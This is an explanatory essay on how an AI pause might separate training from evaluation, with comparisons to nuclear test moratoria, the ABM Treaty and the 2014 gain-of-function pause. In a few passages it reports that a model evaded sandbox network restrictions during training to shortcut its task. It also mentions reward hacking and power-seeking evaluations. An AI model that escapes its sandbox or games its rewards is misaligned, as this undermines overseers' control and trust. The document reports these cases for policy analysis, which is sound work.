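# Whether testing and evaluation count as training or development when an AI pause is defined

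## How training and evaluation differ inside an AI laboratory

An AI pause, or moratorium, is a temporary stop, agreed or imposed, to some work on artificial intelligence. Campaigners, legislators and treaty drafters have proposed pauses, and each proposal has to specify which activities stop. Most would stop training, the computation that changes the numbers inside a model. Most also assume that evaluation, or testing, will continue, because people want to know what existing models can do. But training and evaluation use the same models, tasks and computers, and in 2026 several serious incidents happened during tests.

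Suppose a pause takes effect when a developer is halfway through training a new frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of capability of its time. The developer stops training but asks to keep testing the unfinished model, because nobody yet knows whether it could help someone build a weapon. The answer matters to anyone deciding whether to finish the model, lock it away or delete it. But the tests would run on the chips the training job was using, on similar tasks, and would produce similar records. If the developer keeps those records, it may be able to train on them once the pause ends. Whether the pause covers this testing depends on how its text defines training and testing, and understanding those definitions requires some knowledge of how laboratories make models.

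### From raw text to a released model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training is any computation that changes the weights. Inference is running the model to produce output without changing the weights.

The Allen Institute for AI has given one of the fullest public accounts of the process. In *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), it published the data, code and intermediate versions of its models along with the finished weights. Its largest model has 32 billion parameters, which is small compared with a frontier model, but developers of larger models describe much the same sequence of steps.

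Pre-training comes first. The model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, and an optimiser adjusts the weights after each batch to make the correct token more likely. Pre-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo on 5.5 trillion tokens took about nine and a half days on 512 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) and then 35 days on 1,024. Two short stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and one on long documents. The three stages together took about 47 days.

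Any later training of the same model is post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a narrower set of examples, such as worked answers to imitate or pairs of better and worse answers. It also includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the optimiser changes the weights to make high scores more likely. The Olmo team spent about nine days on post-training, running each stage several times with different settings.

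RL has been taking a growing share of training computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimated that post-training used about 20% of the computation for the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's R1 model, and treated even that share as a sign of change. A year later, post-training could take the larger share. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pre-training of the company's Beam model took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, while RL took four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs and produced over 100 million attempts at tasks. If every chip ran throughout, that is roughly 135,000 GPU-days of pre-training and 294,000 of RL. Beam was still improving with more RL when the run ended. A pause that covered only pre-training would not have restricted the RL, which used most of that chip time.

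Developers evaluate a model throughout training by saving copies of its weights, called checkpoints or snapshots, at intervals and testing them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), the document it published about the models' tests and safeguards, describes evaluating several snapshots during training. The company then judges the model's risk from the version it means to release and from the trend leading up to it.

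Before release, a developer usually deploys a model internally, using it for its own work, and this can begin early. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic explains that it used to let staff work with a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour window in which only a small group could use the model while staff ran about a dozen quick assessments. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and lifted the restriction. Anthropic discovered the most concerning behaviours only later, in monitored internal use, so the internal deployment in practice also served as a test and revealed more than the official one had.

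Release, or external deployment, makes a model available to people outside the laboratory. It does not require a change to the weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have the same weights but different safeguards. Not every model is released. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk report of August 2026, describes a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic intended to keep for internal use. Texts about pauses differ on whether internal use counts as deployment. This matters in practice for the half-trained model in the example, because some of the developer's engineers may already be working with it by the Monday of the pause.

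### An evaluation run beside an RL step

An evaluation run goes like this:

1. Staff pick a checkpoint and a set of tasks.
2. The model attempts each task, often many times. Each attempt is a rollout. In a mathematics problem the rollout is a stretch of reasoning with an answer at the end; in a programming task it may be a long alternation of commands and the computer's replies.
3. A checking program, another model or a person scores each rollout.
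4. Staff average the scores and report them.

An RL step has the same first three items. In the fourth, the training software uses the scores to change the weights, copies the new weights to the machines that run the model, and starts again with a fresh batch of tasks. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "generate-evaluate-update loop" and notes that laboratories generate training rollouts with the same inference software that serves customers. Some details differ. For instance, a training rollout must include the probability the model gave to each token, and these probabilities must agree with those the training software computes.

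The overlap goes as far as the statistics. In a common RL method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model makes a group of attempts at one task, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes 64 attempts at a programming task and 16 pass. With a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0, the group mean is 0.25, which is also the pass rate an evaluation would report. The standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failed attempt about −0.6. The update then makes the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

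If all 64 attempts fail, or all pass, the standard deviation and every advantage are zero. Gholipour and colleagues call such a group degenerate. It uses its full share of computation but contributes nothing to the update. For that task, the RL step produces only a pass rate of 0% or 100%, which is an evaluation result.

Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and counting them shows how much of an RL step is work that an evaluation would do anyway. The standard estimates, which Erben and colleagues also use, are 2 FLOP per parameter per token for inference and 6 for training. Inference takes one multiplication and one addition for each parameter as the model processes a token. Training takes the same 2 FLOP, plus about 4 more to work backwards through the network and calculate how each weight should change. In models that use only some of their weights for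 any given token, only the active ones count. Beam, for example, has 501 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active.

A model with 100 billion active parameters that made 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, at 20,000 tokens per attempt, would use 1.28 billion tokens. This example assumes that the RL update uses a tenth of the attempts.

| | Evaluation run | RL step |
|---|---|---|
| Generating 1.28 billion tokens, at 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP each | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 × 10²⁰ |
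| Updating the weights on 128 million of them, at 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP each | none | 0.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Total FLOP | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 3.3 × 10²⁰ |

So about three quarters of the RL step is the same computation as the evaluation. (This leaves out the cost of scoring, which the two would share.)

This depends heavily on the assumption that a tenth of the rollouts are used to update the weights, which has some basis in practice. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that generates many rollouts, scores them all, and updates the weights on a chosen few. When scores are pass or fail, the method chooses equal numbers of passes and failures if there are enough of each, because the contrast between them carries most of the information. With 64 rollouts, a tenth would be about three of each. In experiments on models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, the method reached the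 best accuracy of ordinary GRPO at least 1.7 times faster. It helps because chips can efficiently generate many rollouts in parallel, while updates are limited by memory.

But many RL runs update on every attempt, and in those runs generation accounts for only a quarter of the FLOP. More generally, if the update uses a fraction *f* of the attempts, generation accounts for 1/(1 + 3*f*) of the FLOP, which is 77% when *f* is a tenth and half when *f* is a third.

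Inference takes a larger share of machine time than of arithmetic, because generating text one token at a time leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Reflection AI assigned between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs to inference for each GPU that computed updates. Ettinger and colleagues used about five times as much compute for inference as for training in the RL stage of their 32-billion-parameter model, and about 14 times as much for their 7-billion-parameter model. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that rollout took 84% of RL time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers could run to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% and 58% in their own tests, which had shorter answers.

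There are exceptions. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that in its experiments on multi-step tool use, the update took longer than the rollouts, even with four attempts per task. At the other extreme, Erben and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself, used 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each training move and 10¹¹ FLOP, about 500 times less, to train on it. Three quarters is a reasonable figure for the worked example, but a treaty could not rely on it as a constant.

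### How evaluation feeds training

An evaluation does not change a model's weights while it runs, but its results and by-products can still affect the next round of training in at least five ways.

Developers use evaluations to choose between checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues ran their 100-billion-token stage twice in parallel, merged the resulting models, and used evaluations to decide which versions to keep. Merging combines the weights of several models, typically by averaging them, and takes very little computation. The developer in the example could spend the pause averaging its saved checkpoints and testing the results, and might end up with a better model without running a training job.

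Developers also use evaluations to decide what to train next. The Olmo team built a suite of tests for this purpose, used it on small models trained on candidate data, and applied the resulting choices to the large model. Small models often do no better than chance on hard tasks, so the team grouped related tasks together, devised substitute measures that detect smaller differences, and dropped or enlarged the noisiest tests. Training data can also serve as evaluation evidence. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos Preview's training and had another model summarise them, to learn which behaviours to look for in real use.

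A third route is to keep the transcripts, because a developer can later fine-tune on successful rollouts as worked examples. Standard RL methods usually discard rollouts after each update, but *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats the accumulated rollouts as a second record, alongside the weights, of what the model learned from RL. If that record is good enough to train from, deleting or freezing the weights still leaves usable training data from the run.

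A test environment consists of the files, tools and scoring programs that surround a task. An RL environment has the same parts, so a developer can turn one into the other with little work. The published accounts mostly document efforts to keep them separate. Anthropic built its tests for reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut) separately from its training environments, and Ettinger and colleagues removed overlaps between their RL tasks and earlier training data. Both precautions have a scientific motive, since a model that has trained on a test will get a misleading score. That motive no longer applies once a developer doesn't need the test as a measurement.

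The last route is elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability in an evaluation. This can involve better prompts and tools, but some of it needs a different set of weights. For its tests on biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot of Mythos 5.1, which lacked the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Evaluators can also fine-tune a model on examples of the task itself, which makes it hard to say whether they have revealed an ability or added one. Erben and colleagues cite a model of 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that used about 2% as much computation as the original training. They describe this as eliciting performance, but a developer who wanted a better mathematics model would call the same process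 training.

### Four ways of drawing the line

Definitions of a pause tend to rely on one or more of four criteria: whether the weights change, how much compute the work uses, what the work is for, and whether the running model could do harm.

If the test is whether the weights change, running a frozen checkpoint through a mathematics benchmark is evaluation, because the weights are identical before and after. A harder case is a developer that runs the 1,000 tasks from the worked example during the pause, stores every transcript and score, and postpones the update until the pause is over. No weights have changed, but on the assumptions above the developer has already done about three quarters of the computation for an RL step. This head start is limited because RL works best on rollouts from the current version of the model. As Gholipour and colleagues explain, each update makes the stored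 rollouts more out of date, so the developer would have to generate new ones for most of a long run. Successful transcripts would stay useful for longer as fine-tuning examples.

A compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a rule applies, works well for large pre-training runs. By the 6-FLOP estimate, pre-training Beam on its 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 10,000 times as much as the evaluation in the table, so almost any threshold between the two would separate them. A threshold is harder to apply to a model that improves by thinking for longer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that rules built around the scale of pre-training miss gains from reasoning at inference time. If the developer gives its half-trained model ten times as many tokens per problem, the scores may rise without any increase in training compute.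 Counting inference compute as well would capture this, but it would also capture a great deal of ordinary use by customers.

The total also depends on which operations are counted. Erben and colleagues propose counting computation that updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. RL rollouts therefore count. They would exclude experiments that the developer discards and synthetic data that could train any model. Under a rule like this, the computation used in an evaluation may count toward the training total months later, if someone decides to train on its transcripts.

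Classifying work by its purpose gives a clear answer when a government institute tests a half-trained model for help with biological weapons and writes a report, and nobody else sees the transcripts. The answer is much less clear for safety training. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its weights, possibly through reinforcement learning, but for a reason most supporters of a pause would approve of. Erben and colleagues advise against leaving such training out of the compute total, because techniques that improve safety are often difficult to separate from those that improve capability, and safety techniques can contribute to capability. An exemption by purpose would also have to rely largely on what the developer says it is doing.

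The remaining criterion is what the model could do while it runs, whether in training or evaluation. A model that answers multiple-choice questions on a computer with no network connection and no tools can do very little. An agent, a model that takes actions by itself, is harder to classify when it works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, that may have holes. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview occasionally got around network restrictions during training to download data that let it shortcut its task. It tried in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. At that success rate, the 64,000 rollouts in the worked example would include about six escapes to the internet, whether or not anyone later used the rollouts to update the weights.

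## 1958 to 2017: how moratoria on nuclear tests, missile defence and virus research defined testing

Governments have had to distinguish testing from development before, in rules on nuclear weapons, missile defences and dangerous viruses. Scientists working under those rules soon came to experiments that the wording did not clearly cover, and somebody had to decide whether the rules applied to each one.

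### Small nuclear experiments during the test moratorium

On 31 October 1958 the United States began a voluntary moratorium on nuclear weapons tests. The Soviet Union joined in November, after two more tests of its own. The moratorium covered only tests, and President Eisenhower said in December 1959 that the United States would continue its "active program of weapon research, development and laboratory-type experiments". When the moratorium began, nobody had discussed whether a laboratory experiment with a very small nuclear reaction counted as a test.

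*Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) is an account by Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, of a safety problem that arose during the testing moratorium. A nuclear weapon contains ordinary high explosive, which squeezes uranium or plutonium until a chain reaction takes off. Designers want the weapon to be "one-point safe", meaning that an accident that sets off the explosive at any single point produces no nuclear yield. In June 1959 two designers reported that several weapons in the stockpile, or about to join it, might fail this standard. Four systems that had entered service the year before were in doubt. The military halted some production and restricted handling, but the established way to check a design was a nuclear test, and the moratorium had suspended those.

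The laboratory proposed "hydronuclear" experiments instead. Staff would set off the explosive around far less uranium or plutonium than a nuclear explosion needs, starting with so little that no reaction could occur. They would add a little more each time until they detected a multiplying reaction, and work out from the results how the complete weapon would behave. The Atomic Energy Commission promised Eisenhower that no experiment would release more energy than one pound of high explosive. Eisenhower approved, and the laboratory learned from a message dated 31 December 1959 that this type of experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium.

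Los Alamos ran 35 of them, starting on 12 January 1960, and a second laboratory, Livermore, ran a smaller number in Nevada. The largest release of nuclear energy in the early series was equivalent to about a thousandth of a pound of high explosive. The largest of all, in June 1961, was equivalent to four-tenths of a pound. The Hiroshima bomb released the equivalent of roughly 30 million pounds. The programme stopped when the Soviet Union resumed full-scale testing on 1 September 1961.

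Thorn and Westervelt point out that nobody had officially defined a nuclear explosion, so there was no official standard for deciding whether these experiments were nuclear tests. They suggest a threshold of about one kilocalorie per gram of nuclear material, which is what high explosive itself releases per gram. The largest Los Alamos release, about 180 kilocalories, would reach that threshold only in a device with less than 180 grams of nuclear material, much less than a weapon uses. The laboratory's label was therefore reasonable, but the government that wanted the experiments also decided, in secret, whether they counted as nuclear tests. Hardly anyone outside Los Alamos noticed the programme until Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, described it in a 1976 memoir.

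The experiments also went beyond checking safety. Between two safety series, staff used the method to gather better data on how the nuclear materials behave under pressure. They worked out the specification for a safer version of a weapon about to enter production. The work also rebuilt a team that the laboratory needed when full testing resumed. This resembles the way an AI laboratory uses evaluation results in the next round of training, but physics limited how much the experiments could contribute to weapon development. The newer weapons were "boosted", meaning they used a fusion reaction that starts only after the weapon has released a good deal of nuclear energy. Thorn and Westervelt judged that experiments that stopped far short of that point could contribute essentially nothing to new boosted designs. Even the safer version stayed on paper until after the moratorium, because nobody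 could confirm that it would work.

Thorn and Westervelt, who were writing for a weapons laboratory, conclude that a country relying on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble under a test ban. Their account also shows that a permitted amount can easily grow. When the Carter administration negotiated over a comprehensive ban, its agencies agreed that experiments of up to 100 pounds should remain legal, which was 250 times the largest release at Los Alamos.

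### The test-ban treaty and the meaning of zero

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 was stricter. Article I, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but leaves states free to design weapons, build parts and run simulations. The preamble nevertheless lists "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons" as one benefit of the ban.

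According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2025), nuclear states under a test ban will be unable to deploy new weapon models in full confidence that they work. The ban therefore restrains development indirectly, by prohibiting explosions that other countries can often detect from far away. It is less of a restraint on states with long test records. The United States carried out more than a thousand explosive tests before it stopped in 1992, and has since used computer models and simulations to maintain its weapons. A country with a short test record has much less data to check a simulation against.

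The word "explosion" still needed a lower limit. President Clinton proposed "zero yield" in August 1995. Article I of the treaty gives no number, so the Arms Control Association bases that reading on the negotiating record. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* quotes the State Department's later wording, which rules out "any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind". A supercritical reaction grows because each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one other to split, while a subcritical reaction dies away. A laboratory may therefore still compress plutonium with high explosive, provided the reaction cannot sustain itself. The United States conducted 28 of these subcritical experiments between 1997 and August 2014, according to another Congressional Research Service report, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

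The one-pound limit of 1959 would allow all 35 of the Los Alamos experiments. The zero-yield standard would allow most of them but forbid the few that became supercritical, even though every one was far too small to be a bomb. It would forbid a supercritical experiment whether its purpose was safety or design.

That definition is much clearer than the moratorium's, but it is hard to enforce at very low yields. Such explosions can escape detection without monitoring equipment or an inspection on site, as the Arms Control Association's *A Former Nuclear Test Site’s New Role* explains. Inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 specific states. That has not happened (Arms Control Association, 2025), so a state could comply fully and still be unable to prove it. American officials have questioned whether Russia and China keep to zero yield.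 The head of the US nuclear weapons agency offered to let other countries bring radiation detectors to its subcritical experiments if they would do the same, but talks had not begun when the Arms Control Association described the offer.

### "Develop, test, or deploy" in the missile treaty

By 1972 the Soviet Union had a missile defence around Moscow, and the United States was building one in North Dakota. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) limited how many defences against long-range nuclear missiles each country could deploy. In Article V each side also agreed not to "develop, test, or deploy" such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. Article IV exempted fixed land-based defences used for development or testing from the deployment limits, as long as they stood at agreed test ranges with no more than 15 launchers in total.

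The ABM Treaty defines neither "develop" nor "test", and it does not mention research. American officials told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development began at field testing, so the word "develop" added little to the word "test". Harbour explains in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* that laboratory research was left alone for a practical reason, which was that neither side could have verified a ban on it. On the officials' reading, engineers could design a space-based interceptor, build one and test it indoors, but they would break the treaty when they took a prototype outside. They could even test individual parts in space, if no part amounted to a "component" able to do the job of an interceptor, launcher or radar.

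A larger dispute began on 6 October 1985, when Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty permitted development and testing of systems based on "new physical concepts". Reagan's proposed missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative, might use lasers or particle beams in space. Supporters of McFarlane's reading cited Article II, which describes a missile defence as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. If the treaty covered only those, they argued, Article V did not apply to a laser. The two governments had also agreed in 1972 to discuss specific limits on systems using "other physical principles" if they appeared. Supporters reasoned that there would be little need for such discussions if the treaty already banned those systems. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's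 Strategic Defense Initiative* defended this position and objected that critics were reading Article V in isolation.

The State Department (1972) had given the Senate a different explanation when it submitted the treaty. It wrote that Article II defines a missile defence by its function, which is to counter strategic missiles in flight, and merely notes what such systems "currently" contain. On this stricter reading, a laser in space that shot down missiles would be a space-based missile defence, and Article V would forbid testing it. The agreement about other physical principles would still have a purpose, because it would apply to a laser at a fixed site on land, which a government could develop and test but could not deploy without further negotiation. The stricter reading is more convincing because it accounts for both passages.

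Congress settled the matter in practice by refusing to fund tests that the strict reading did not allow, as Harbour describes. The United States left the treaty in June 2002, according to NTI, a nuclear security organisation. Even then, the restriction on development had not been very tight. Coyle and Rhinelander (2001), in *National Missile Defense and the ABM Treaty*, argued that the United States should stay because it could continue developing a national missile defence for many years without violating the treaty.

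### The pause on gain-of-function research

The 2014 pause on virus research comes closest to the problem of defining an AI pause, because the government wanted testing to continue. Gain-of-function research changes an organism to give it new or stronger properties, sometimes making a virus more contagious to learn how that might happen in nature. After accidents at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding on 17 October for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It exempted the "characterization or testing" of natural strains of these viruses, except where scientists could reasonably expect the tests themselves to make a strain spread more easily or cause worse disease. The head of a funding agency could also grant an exception for research urgently necessary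 to public health or national security.

Under this rule, whether an activity is exempt depends on its expected result, not its name. Measuring how well a wild flu virus infects ferrets would be exempt, but passing the virus from ferret to ferret to see whether it adapts would probably not be, even if the scientist called it a test, because a more transmissible virus is a likely outcome.

Scientists found the rule difficult to apply. Days after the announcement, KCUR's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) quoted the virologist Paul Duprex as saying, "People don't completely understand what is allowed and what is not allowed." It reported that Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher, had received an order to stop projects that included surveillance of circulating viruses. Kanta Subbarao, a government biologist, wanted to create a form of MERS that made mice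 sick, because researchers had no small animal in which to test treatments. She wanted the new form for testing, but creating it meant strengthening the virus, at least in mice.

In November the U.S. Government published answers to common questions about the pause. Surveillance could continue unless it involved enhancing the viruses. The pause did not cover computer modelling or work on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus. Funding agencies would decide unclear cases one by one. Whether the pause was binding depended on the type of funding. Work under contract had stopped, while scientists with existing grants were only asked to pause voluntarily.

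The uncertainty continued into 2016. In a letter from that year, released by Judicial Watch (2022), a group that sues for government documents, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) held back the next instalment of a coronavirus grant. Officials were concerned about an aim titled "Testing predictions of CoV inter-species transmission", and wanted to know what its experiments would do to the viruses before they released the money.

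NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause. The final count was 21, and 10 of those later received funding through exemptions, its director told reporters, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The government had planned to finish in under a year, but the pause lasted more than three. When it ended, officials still had not decided what to do about a handful of the flu and MERS studies, according to *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*.

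According to minutes of the NSABB (2016), the government's biosecurity advisers reported in January 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed extra oversight, namely those that could produce a highly transmissible, highly virulent pathogen likely to resist control. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) replaced the pause with case-by-case review along similar lines. The 2014 pause had named three kinds of virus. The new rule covered any pathogen, but only if the enhanced version was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease. A version of MERS that sickened mice could therefore be covered by the 2014 wording but not by the 2017 wording.

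Reviewers also had to consider whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch saw a loophole. Only a dangerous experiment can show whether a natural strain could evolve to be highly contagious, so a scientist who asks that question can always say there is no safe alternative.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The nuclear agreements banned testing but not design, because other countries could detect an explosion and designers needed one. Most proposals for an AI pause instead stop training and let tests continue, although some draft treaties also restrict research. An AI evaluation produces no signal that a foreign government could detect. It also has no threshold like criticality, the physical point below which designers learn little from an experiment about the weapons they most want to build. A developer can train on the successful transcripts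 of even a small evaluation.

The 2014 exception transfers more easily. A pause on AI could exempt the evaluation of existing models unless the developer could reasonably expect the work to make a model more capable. Running a benchmark on fixed weights would be exempt, but a developer would need a waiver to fine-tune a model to bring out its full skill in biology, much as Subbarao would have needed one for the mouse virus. But officials in 2014 had about twenty projects to examine, with aims written in grant applications, while an AI developer may run evaluations every day. The virus rule also dealt with changes that happened during the experiment. If a developer stores evaluation transcripts and trains on them a year later, the evaluation itself has not made the model more capable, so the exception would also need to cover later use of the records.

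## 2023 and 2024: a pause on training, with evaluation as the trigger

The best-known call for an AI pause, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), was much less detailed than the virus rule of 2014. The non-profit asked all AI laboratories to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 31,000 people signed.

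### A pause defined by comparison with GPT-4

The letter asked for a stop to training only. The Future of Life Institute wrote that this did not mean "a pause on AI development in general". Laboratories and outside experts would spend the time writing shared safety protocols, while researchers worked on making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, added that people could keep using systems already on the market. Neither text lists evaluation as something to stop. A developer with a half-trained model would have had to stop the training run, but could have kept testing the model or using it internally.

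The permission to improve existing systems fits poorly with the rest. Making GPT-4 more accurate would normally involve post-training, and if OpenAI fine-tuned it to do better at mathematics, the result might count as a system more powerful than GPT-4. If "training" means only pre-training, the conflict disappears, but reinforcement learning is left unrestricted.

A bigger problem is that nobody can compare a model's power with GPT-4's until the model exists. At the start of a training run, a developer can forecast fairly well how accurately the model will predict text, but not which abilities it will have. The institute itself complained that large models were "unpredictable" and had "emergent capabilities". A developer might therefore find out that it had broken the pause only after training and evaluating the model. Even then, the answer could depend on the choice of tests, since a model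 may be better than GPT-4 at programming but worse at law.

The Future of Life Institute answered this objection in its FAQ by describing the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, and suggesting that a pause could apply above some threshold. It also restated its demand there as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", but a limit on size is a different rule from a limit on computation. If a developer trains a model with half as many parameters as GPT-4 on four times as much text, the model is smaller than GPT-4 but its training takes about twice the computation. Nobody knows whether it is more powerful than GPT-4 until somebody tests it.

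A developer chooses a model's size and training compute in advance, so it could apply the size rule or the compute rule before starting. But each rule needed a number, and OpenAI had published neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute. The compute rule also works only while capability depends on large training runs, which became less true over the next three years.

*The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, opposes a government moratorium. It argues that no US agency had clear authority to order one, and that a developer could claim a First Amendment right to train on lawfully collected data. Enforcement would depend on companies and universities certifying their own compliance. Unlike uranium, data and computing power are easy to obtain and have endless permitted uses, so officials would rarely catch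 a violation without a whistleblower. The ban would also be hard to define: which measure of size to use, who would measure it, and whether to include related technologies that might allow powerful AI "with smaller systems or less training than before".

The FAQ already had the best reply to the point about enforcement. The pause concerned only the largest training runs, which very few developers could carry out. A government would not need a list of every company and university doing AI research if it could watch the few with enough chips, and the letter had asked for tracking of large pools of computing power. A compute threshold would also settle which measure to use. But the institute had no comparable answer on related technologies. If researchers keep improving training methods during a pause, developers can get more from the same computation when the pause ends. The gain might be modest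 over six months, but it would grow with every extension.

Brookings also predicted that as the six months ran out, some people would want to extend the moratorium for another six, others would want to lift it, and others would want to change the list of prohibited activities. The letter asked for protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but the minimum period would expire whether or not anyone had written them. No major laboratory ended up pausing.

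### Evaluations that start and end the pause

Later in 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a pause with no fixed date. The two researchers, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wanted a failed evaluation to start the pause and a passed one to help end it. Their scheme has five steps:

1. The developer or an outside auditor tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons.
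2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing and deploying similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on models like the one that failed.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates the failure and tries to make the model safer.
5. Developers resume work once they reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one the model failed.

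The stop in step 2 covers current and scheduled training runs, and explicitly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements supply the scores. Developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and hold back related publications. Alaga and Schuett were less sure whether developers should stop the related research, and they left open how similar two models must be.

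The developer keeps testing the model during step 4 to work out why it failed, and may bring in auditors to repeat the original tests. Alaga and Schuett thought interpretability research, which studies a model's inner workings, was too slow to be practical during a pause, so most of the evidence would have to come from running the model and observing what it does.

Step 4 also allows fine-tuning and RLHF, which step 2 forbids, if their purpose is to make the model safer. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that RLHF can also make a model more capable. They suggest limiting the data and computation used for safety work and capping how much capability it may add. Enforcing that cap would require evaluating the model before and after each round of safety training.

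They also compare some evaluations to gain-of-function research. To find out whether a model will seek power, for example, an evaluator tries to get it to do so, and a careless evaluator could increase the danger. In their scheme, the developer should isolate the model as soon as an evaluation reveals a dangerous capability, but that evaluation may itself have been run under weaker precautions.

Alaga and Schuett worked out four versions of the scheme. In the voluntary one, developers publish their results and rely on public pressure to make each other pause. It needs no contract or law, but nobody can force a developer to comply, and a developer that runs its own tests can arrange them so that its model passes. Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other three versions.

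Developers could instead sign a contract to commission outside evaluations, report failures to one another and pause together. But competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, under Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union or Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, and American courts may not accept the public benefit as a defence. Each developer could reduce this risk by signing separately with a third party, such as the industry's Frontier Model Forum. A developer with a very profitable model might also pay the penalty for breaking the contract rather than pause.

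Alaga and Schuett found it most promising to have a single auditor test every participant's models and tell all of them when to stop and when to resume. The tests would be consistent, and the developers would not need to discuss their plans with each other. But one organisation would have great power over companies that could lose billions of dollars in a pause, and in 2023 only ARC Evals looked able to do the job. With several auditors, a company that had fallen behind might welcome failing a test, because the leaders would have to stop too.

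In the fourth version, the law requires the evaluations and the pause, and a regulator decides when work may resume. Alaga and Schuett thought governments should eventually do this because it offers the strongest enforcement and gives elected authorities a role. But legislation is slow, companies would lobby to weaken it, and its drafters would have to define "frontier AI model" and "dangerous capabilities" in words that stay accurate as the technology changes. Every version also needs a threshold for failing the tests, which Alaga and Schuett did not propose.

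In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

### What companies promised to stop

Companies began making similar promises. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. It defined scaling as "broadly increasing the capabilities and intelligence of AI systems", through more training compute or better algorithms. Under this definition, a pause on scaling would stop work on a more efficient training method but allow tests on fixed weights.

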